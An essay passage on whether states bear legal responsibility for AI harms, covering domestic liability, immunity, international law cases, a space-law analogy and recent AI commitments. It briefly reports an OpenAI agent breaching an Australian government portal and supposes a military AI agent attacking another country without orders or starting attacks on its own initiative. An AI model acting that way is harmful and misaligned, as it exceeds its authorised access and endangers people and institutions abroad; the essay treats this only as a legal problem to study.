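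Many governments go further and promote AI. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that the G7 leaders' 2025 statement on AI doesn't contain the word "safety", although the group had produced a code of conduct on AI's risks two years earlier. President Trump signed an order to speed up environmental permits for data centres, and the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. In 2023 France opposed European rules for general-purpose AI that it had proposed about 18 months earlier. By then a former French minister had co-founded the AI company Mistral, and he warned that the costs of complying might put it out of business. Kraus also blames competition with China and pressure from industry for the wider shift away from AI safety.

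A state can promote AI in several ways, and they don't all affect its responsibility equally.

If S gives F $30 million towards its training run, and F couldn't have raised the money elsewhere, S has helped to cause the run. In an English court, S could no longer argue that the victims would have been in the same position if it had done nothing, but the victims would still have to show that a funder owed them a duty. An American court would almost certainly call the grant a policy choice.

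If S buys F's models for its army or hospitals, it gives F money but can also require safety tests as a condition of the contract. A state that buys without asking for tests is more to blame than one that never dealt with F. The purchase may also protect F from liability. In 1988 the US Supreme Court heard a case about a Marine who drowned in a crashed helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The court held that a manufacturer isn't liable for a design flaw in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them and the manufacturer disclosed the dangers it knew about.

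Repealing a safety rule is morally worse than never making one, because a government has to think about a rule to repeal it, and companies and the public may have come to rely on it. But English negligence law might treat the two alike, as the case about the painted road suggests.

Shielding F from lawsuits seems the most serious, because it takes away the victims' claim against the party most at fault. It may be justified if S gives the victims something in return. In 1986 the United States limited lawsuits against the makers of childhood vaccines, but also created a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, for people injured by the vaccines. If S shielded F and offered the victims nothing, it would be deciding in advance that they should bear the loss, and it could hardly blame F for not compensating them.

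### Should governments be immune?

One argument for immunity is that voters should decide how much risk to accept. If S's parliament debated frontier AI and chose to allow it, a judge who awarded $20 billion against the state would in effect be overruling parliament and setting the national budget. Judges also hear from the victims of an AI attack, but not from the patients who would have had fewer nurses if S had spent more on AI inspectors.

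Liability might also push S towards banning too much. If S had to pay the $15 billion that F can't, permitting the training run would expose S to an expected bill of $75 million. S would face no liability for a ban, because people can't sue over a cure that nobody discovered. If S considered only lawsuits, it would therefore ban a model worth $1 billion to its people to avoid an expected loss of $100 million.

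This argument assumes that governments respond to damages as companies do. The law professor Daryl Levinson questioned that assumption in 2000. Officials don't pay the damages themselves, and ministers care more about votes than about a bill their successors may have to pay. If he is right, liability would cause less over-regulation than its critics fear, but it would also do less to make S careful.

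The better argument against immunity is about who bears the loss. After F has paid its $5 billion, each of the 10,000 victims is still $1.5 million short. If S paid the rest, it would cost each of its 50 million citizens $300. Since they all stood to gain from S's decision to let F go ahead, it seems fair for them to share the cost. Sisk makes a similar point about ordinary government negligence. Lord Toulson, a British judge, took the opposite view in 2015. He thought that setting up a public service to protect people doesn't oblige the public to compensate them for a criminal's acts whenever the service fails.

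Where courts won't intervene, people have to rely on political accountability. Voters can remove a government, legislators can question ministers, and inquiries can publish what officials knew. Malcolm Tindall's widow received no damages from the police over his death, but she did learn what had gone wrong. A disciplinary tribunal found three officers guilty of misconduct, and an inquest jury concluded that the police should have closed the road.

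Political accountability works poorly when a harm affects few people or appears long after the decision that allowed it. The 10,000 victims are one in 5,000 of S's citizens, too few to decide most elections, and the rest of the country votes on taxes and hospitals as well as AI. By the time of the attack, the ministers who permitted the training run may have retired. Voters also can't punish a decision they don't know about, so elections can work as a check only if S publishes its warnings and test results.

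A country can use both courts and voters to hold its government responsible. A parliament that wants to keep policy decisions out of court but still make officials do their jobs can write a few firm duties into law, such as reading the results of every hacking test before a release, and accept liability if officials ignore those duties. It can also promise, before any attack happens, to compensate victims, so that they don't wait decades for payment. Foreigners hurt by F's model would still have no vote in S, and might have to ask their own governments to complain on their behalf.

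## Does international law make a state answer for AI built on its territory?

Suppose the criminal attacks hospitals and banks in a neighbouring country, T, so that T's people suffer the whole $20 billion loss. They can't vote in state S, and S's courts would probably turn them away. But T's government could bring a claim against S under international law.

Such claims usually start from a set of articles by the International Law Commission (2001), a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles aren't a treaty, since the UN General Assembly only took note of them, but courts treat most of them as a statement of law that binds every state. Under the articles, a state must answer for an act or omission that is legally its own and breaks one of its international obligations. T could argue that firm F's conduct counts as S's own, or that S broke a separate duty by failing to control F.

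### When a company acts for the state

The Iranian hostage crisis illustrates both arguments. In November 1979 students stormed the American embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, found no proof that the students had acted for Iran in the initial attack. Iran was still at fault from the first day because it did nothing to protect the embassy. The occupation became Iran's own act once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and ordered it to continue.

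S would be responsible if it endorsed the cyberattack on its neighbour, but it's unlikely to do that. It would also be responsible if F was exercising governmental power, for instance by running border checks under a law, or if S had instructed, directed or controlled the attack. General support isn't enough. In 1986 the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, who were fighting Nicaragua's government. But it didn't hold the United States responsible for the contras' crimes, because nobody had shown that it controlled the operations in which they committed them. So licensing F, subsidising it, buying its models or even owning it wouldn't by itself make S responsible for F's conduct.

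The answer is different if S's army runs the model. The articles make a state responsible for what its soldiers do while acting as soldiers, even when they exceed their orders. If the army's AI agent attacked T without orders, it would be odd to excuse S because the agent was software and not a soldier.

### Helping another state do wrong

A state is also responsible if it helps another state break international law, knows the circumstances, and would itself break it by doing the same thing. Suppose S sells a dictatorship an AI system that identifies dissidents from phone records, knowing that the police torture the dissidents it identifies. S is responsible for its help, though not necessarily for everything the police do.

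Lawyers disagree about what S must have known and intended. The article mentions only knowledge, but the commission's commentary says the helper must intend to make the wrongful act easier. On the stricter reading, S could avoid responsibility by showing that it only wanted the money. American law treats gun makers in a similar way. A state that licenses exports of chips or models one buyer at a time would at least find it hard to claim ignorance.

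This rule doesn't help T, because S helped a company, not another state. T's best argument is that S broke its own duty to prevent harm.

### Four cases on preventing harm

The duty to prevent harm goes back to a dispute about fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, which damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may "use or permit the use of its territory" to cause serious injury by fumes in another, if the evidence is clear and convincing. It ordered compensation and limits on the smelter's emissions. *Trail Smelter* established that permitting a harmful activity can be wrongful, but it offers little guidance on foresight, because the fumes had been doing visible damage for years.

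In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the ICJ held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines in its waters. Two British warships had hit the mines in October 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, and the court refused to assume that Albania knew about them just because it controlled the area. But Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and experts said its lookouts would have seen anyone laying mines. The court concluded that Albania must have known and could easily have warned the ships. A state can therefore be liable for a danger that an unidentified party created, and a court can infer from circumstances that the state knew about it.

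The third case, *Pulp Mills* (2010), concerned a Finnish company's pulp mill on the river between Uruguay and Argentina. The ICJ held that a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid significant damage to its neighbour's environment, which includes both passing rules and enforcing them with some vigilance. If a project may do serious harm across a border, the state must assess the risk before work starts. The court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform Argentina in time, but that Argentina hadn't proved the mill was polluting the river unlawfully. A state can therefore break the procedural part of its duty even if no harm follows.

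The ICJ's fullest account of when a state's duty of prevention begins is in its *Bosnia Genocide* judgment (2007). In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. The court held that Serbia had failed to prevent the genocide, though it didn't find that Serbia had committed it or been complicit in it. The duty begins as soon as a state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk of genocide. How much the state must then do depends on its influence over the people concerned, and Serbia had a great deal. Serbia couldn't excuse itself by claiming that its efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded.

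This standard is due diligence, which requires a state to use the means reasonably available to prevent harm but doesn't require it to succeed. A state breaks the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide happens. Bosnia received no compensation because it couldn't show with enough certainty that Serbia could have stopped the killing.

### The climate opinion of 2025

In 2023 the General Assembly asked the ICJ what states must do about climate change, and what follows if they don't. The court's unanimous answer of July 2025, which the United Nations published as *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025), brings these cases together. Advisory opinions don't bind states, but the law firm Slaughter and May describes them as highly persuasive.

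The court rejected some governments' argument that they couldn't be responsible for emissions by private companies. It said that a state's own failure to regulate the companies can be the wrong, so nobody needs to attribute the companies' conduct to the state. It added that a state may breach its duties by, for example, granting licences to explore for fossil fuels or paying subsidies. If the same reasoning applied to AI, T wouldn't need to show that F was acting for S.

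The court also rejected the excuse that each state's contribution is too small or too hard to separate from other states' contributions. Activities that are harmless alone may do significant harm together, and states must consider that combined effect. An injured state can bring a claim against any one responsible state without suing the rest, and a court can divide responsibility for the damage among them.

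Compensation is harder to get. A state can be responsible without having caused any damage. It must then stop breaking its duty and may have to promise not to break it again. To receive compensation, the injured state must show a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between the wrong and its loss. The court held that this link cannot be presumed but is not impossible to prove.

The court held that every state has a legal interest in protecting the climate. Even a country that has suffered no injury can therefore demand that another stop breaking its duty, though it can't claim damages for itself.

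### How far does this carry over to AI?

The ICJ was writing about the environment, and T's hospitals and banks aren't part of the environment in the ordinary sense. The principle in *Corfu Channel* is broader and covers any use of a state's territory that violates other states' rights. But governments disagree about how it applies to computers. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries agreed that states shouldn't knowingly let people use their territory for wrongful cyber operations, and called this a voluntary norm. France treats the duty as binding, while Britain and Israel have doubted that it is law yet.

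The evidence about AI's dangers is also less settled than the evidence about climate change. The court called the standard of due diligence for the climate "stringent" partly because science has established the danger beyond dispute. It relied heavily on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports summarise that science for governments. The *International AI Safety Report* does something similar for AI, but experts disagree on some of what it covers. Climate treaties also gave the court a temperature goal for judging national plans, whereas no treaty specifies how good at hacking a model may be before a state must prevent its release.

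These differences weaken T's claim, but several parts of the opinion still help T:

- **Size of the risk.** The court considers probability and severity together, so a small chance of a very large loss may be enough. It gives no figure that would settle whether 1 in 200 is too high.
- **Looking for danger.** Due diligence requires states to seek out the scientific information they need. S couldn't defend itself by saying that it had closed its AI testing office and so knew nothing.
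- **Wealth.** Rich states with capable governments must do more than poor ones. Most frontier developers are in countries that can afford inspectors.
- **Informal standards.** Non-binding rules and recommended technical practices can help to define proper care. If most countries with frontier developers required a hacking test, a court could hold it against S that it didn't.

On this reasoning, S should at least have required F to test the model and should have warned T if the results were alarming. It doesn't follow that S should have banned the training run, since due diligence requires only reasonable measures.

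Australia would have a weak claim against the United States over the OpenAI agent's breach of the Australian government portal, because there is no public evidence that American officials knew about the breach at the time and the harm seems to have been limited. But the United States now knows that its companies' agents can break into foreign systems, so American officials could hardly say they had no warning if another agent shut down an Australian hospital next year.

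The court's treatment of cumulative causes would help a claim about the AI race more than a claim about a single attack. If five states each let their developers race, T could try to hold any one of them responsible for its part. With climate change, scientists can estimate how much each country has emitted, and a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. There is no comparable measure of each country's contribution to the danger from AI. A country's share of the world's compute would be a poor substitute, because a state that closely supervises large training runs may add less danger than one that ignores smaller runs.

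### Are states already obliged to regulate AI?

Druzin and colleagues think states needn't wait for a treaty. They distinguish risks that scientists agree about, risks that scientists accept but can't quantify, and risks whose existence scientists dispute. They put human extinction from AI in the last group. Their evidence that it deserves attention includes a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

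Druzin and colleagues next argue that the precautionary principle covers such risks. States first adopted the principle to protect the environment but have since included it in agreements on chemicals and biotechnology, and trade law allows provisional food safety measures when the evidence is incomplete. Druzin and colleagues conclude that it is now a general principle of international law and should apply especially strongly to irreversible threats. They base the duty to act on human rights law, which requires states to protect life from private companies as well as from their own officials.

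The climate opinion supports part of this. The ICJ held that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". But the court used the precautionary principle to help define an existing duty to protect the environment, and didn't say that the principle applies to every dangerous technology. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite a scholar who thinks it applies only to the environment, and a 2006 World Trade Organization panel that considered its legal status unsettled.

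Uncertainty about the probability of harm both supports the precautionary argument and complicates it. The usual version of the precautionary principle calls for cost-effective measures, and judging cost-effectiveness requires some estimate of how much risk a measure removes. Testing models is cheap enough to qualify on almost any estimate, but a worldwide ban is not. The right to life also protects patients who might die waiting for a cure that AI could have found. Precaution therefore supports a duty to investigate and supervise more than a duty to stop.

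State practice is a further difficulty. Customary law comes from what states generally do because they believe the law requires it, and many governments are promoting frontier AI with few conditions. Druzin and colleagues complain that existing rules don't address extinction at all, but if they are right, that is evidence against a customary duty to address it. They can fairly reply that they are applying an old right to a new danger, as courts did with pollution. Judges would still have to extend the right with little state practice to support them.

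Human rights treaties also mainly protect people within a state's own territory or under its control. For this reason, the European Court of Human Rights in 2024 rejected a climate complaint by young people in Portugal against 32 other countries. T's citizens would face the same obstacle in a claim against S, though it matters less for extinction, which would kill S's own citizens too.

### A duty without a judge

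Even if S has broken international law, T may have no court in which to prove it. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states have consented. They may consent for a single case, in a treaty, or by a general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in advance. Fewer than half the world's countries have made a general acceptance, many with exceptions. The United States withdrew its own in the 1980s, during the case about the contras, and China has none in force. Bosnia could sue Serbia only because the Genocide Convention lets states bring disputes under it to the court.

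Individuals can complain to the UN's Human Rights Committee only about states that have accepted that procedure, which the United States and China haven't. The committee also can't force a state to obey it. The General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on AI without either country's consent. The opinion might clarify what states owe one another, but it wouldn't require anyone to pay T its $20 billion.

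Winning a case doesn't guarantee payment. The International Court of Justice ordered Albania to compensate Britain in 1949, but the two countries didn't settle the debt until the 1990s.

T could still protest, impose lawful sanctions or stop performing some of its own obligations to S until S complied. Those measures work better for a powerful country than for a weak one.

### The satellite that fell on Canada

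Space law is much stricter. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states responsible for their national activities in space, even when private companies carry them out, and requires states to authorise and continually supervise those companies. Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state must pay for damage its space objects do on the ground or to aircraft in flight, however careful it was. A state is a launching state if it launches the object or procures the launch, or if the launch uses its territory or facility. If there are several launching states, the victim's country can recover the full amount from any of them.

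On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canadian and American teams spent months looking for the pieces. Canada spent about C$14 million and claimed just over C$6 million of it from the Soviet Union, citing the Liability Convention among other rules. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability.

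In about three years, Canada got half of what it had claimed, without having to prove that Soviet engineers were careless. Most lawsuits over large disasters take longer. But the case was unusually simple, because everyone knew whose satellite it was and no criminal had interfered with it. The satellite also belonged to a government, so the case didn't test how a state would respond to a claim over a private company's launch.

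A similar rule for AI would change S's incentives. When all the victims are abroad, S loses nothing from the attack and gains most of the model's benefits. If S had to pay T whatever F couldn't, the $60 million precaution would cut S's expected bill from $75 million to $15 million and save F $20 million. S could pay $45 million towards the precaution and F the other $15 million, and both would save money. S would more likely make F pay the full $60 million as a condition of its licence.

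Deciding which state should pay would be harder for AI than for satellites. F might have its headquarters in S, train its model in a data centre in a second country and publish the weights on a server in a third. A satellite stays one object until it breaks up, but thousands of people could copy and alter the model. The space rule would also make S pay for crimes that no reasonable supervision could have prevented, which would be harsh if the model was useful and had many honest users. A narrower rule could cover only attacks that an AI system starts on its own initiative while its developer still controls it. Such attacks would resemble a falling satellite more closely than crimes committed with downloaded weights would.

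This rule is unlikely to emerge unless states deliberately agree to it. In its climate opinion, the ICJ declined even to treat "polluter pays" as a rule that applies directly between states. The Liability Convention exists because the main space powers agreed to it when they were launching nearly all the satellites and each could expect to be a victim as well as a defendant. The United States and China are now in a similar position with AI.

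### What states have promised each other

Governments have so far made only modest promises about AI.

| Commitment | Participants | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention, open for signature since September 2024 | States that ratify it | Yes, once in force for them |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, but not the United States or Britain | No |
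| UN scientific panel and regular dialogue, agreed in August 2025 | UN members | No |
| US–China dialogue and incident channel, agreed in September 2026 | The United States and China | Apparently not |

Druzin and colleagues call the Council of Europe's convention the first binding treaty on the risks of AI, but point out that its principles are very general and that it doesn't specifically address extinction. It also exempts most research on systems that aren't yet available for use, so little of it would probably apply to F's training run. The UN panel may matter more in the long run. If it produced assessments that governments accepted, a court could rely on them as the ICJ relied on climate science.

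The agreement between the United States and China on a communication channel for AI incidents came out of President Xi's visit to Washington. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry listed it among eight points of consensus, which also covered trade. Neither government has presented it as a treaty. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no start date for the channel and that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose.

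By November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were establishing the channel. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying he expects them to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release.

The choice of threshold will matter. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An intrusion like the Australian one would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's.

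Triolo also thought that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. Otherwise it may not know that there is anything to warn others about. In the Australian case, even a perfect hotline would have carried no warning for weeks, because OpenAI itself didn't yet know about the incident.

A state's non-binding promises can still be used against it later. A government that sets up a channel for communicating about AI accidents can't easily claim that it never foresaw an accident. If the United States and China agreed on how to test models before release, a court could use their method to judge whether S had taken proper care, even if S had never signed anything.
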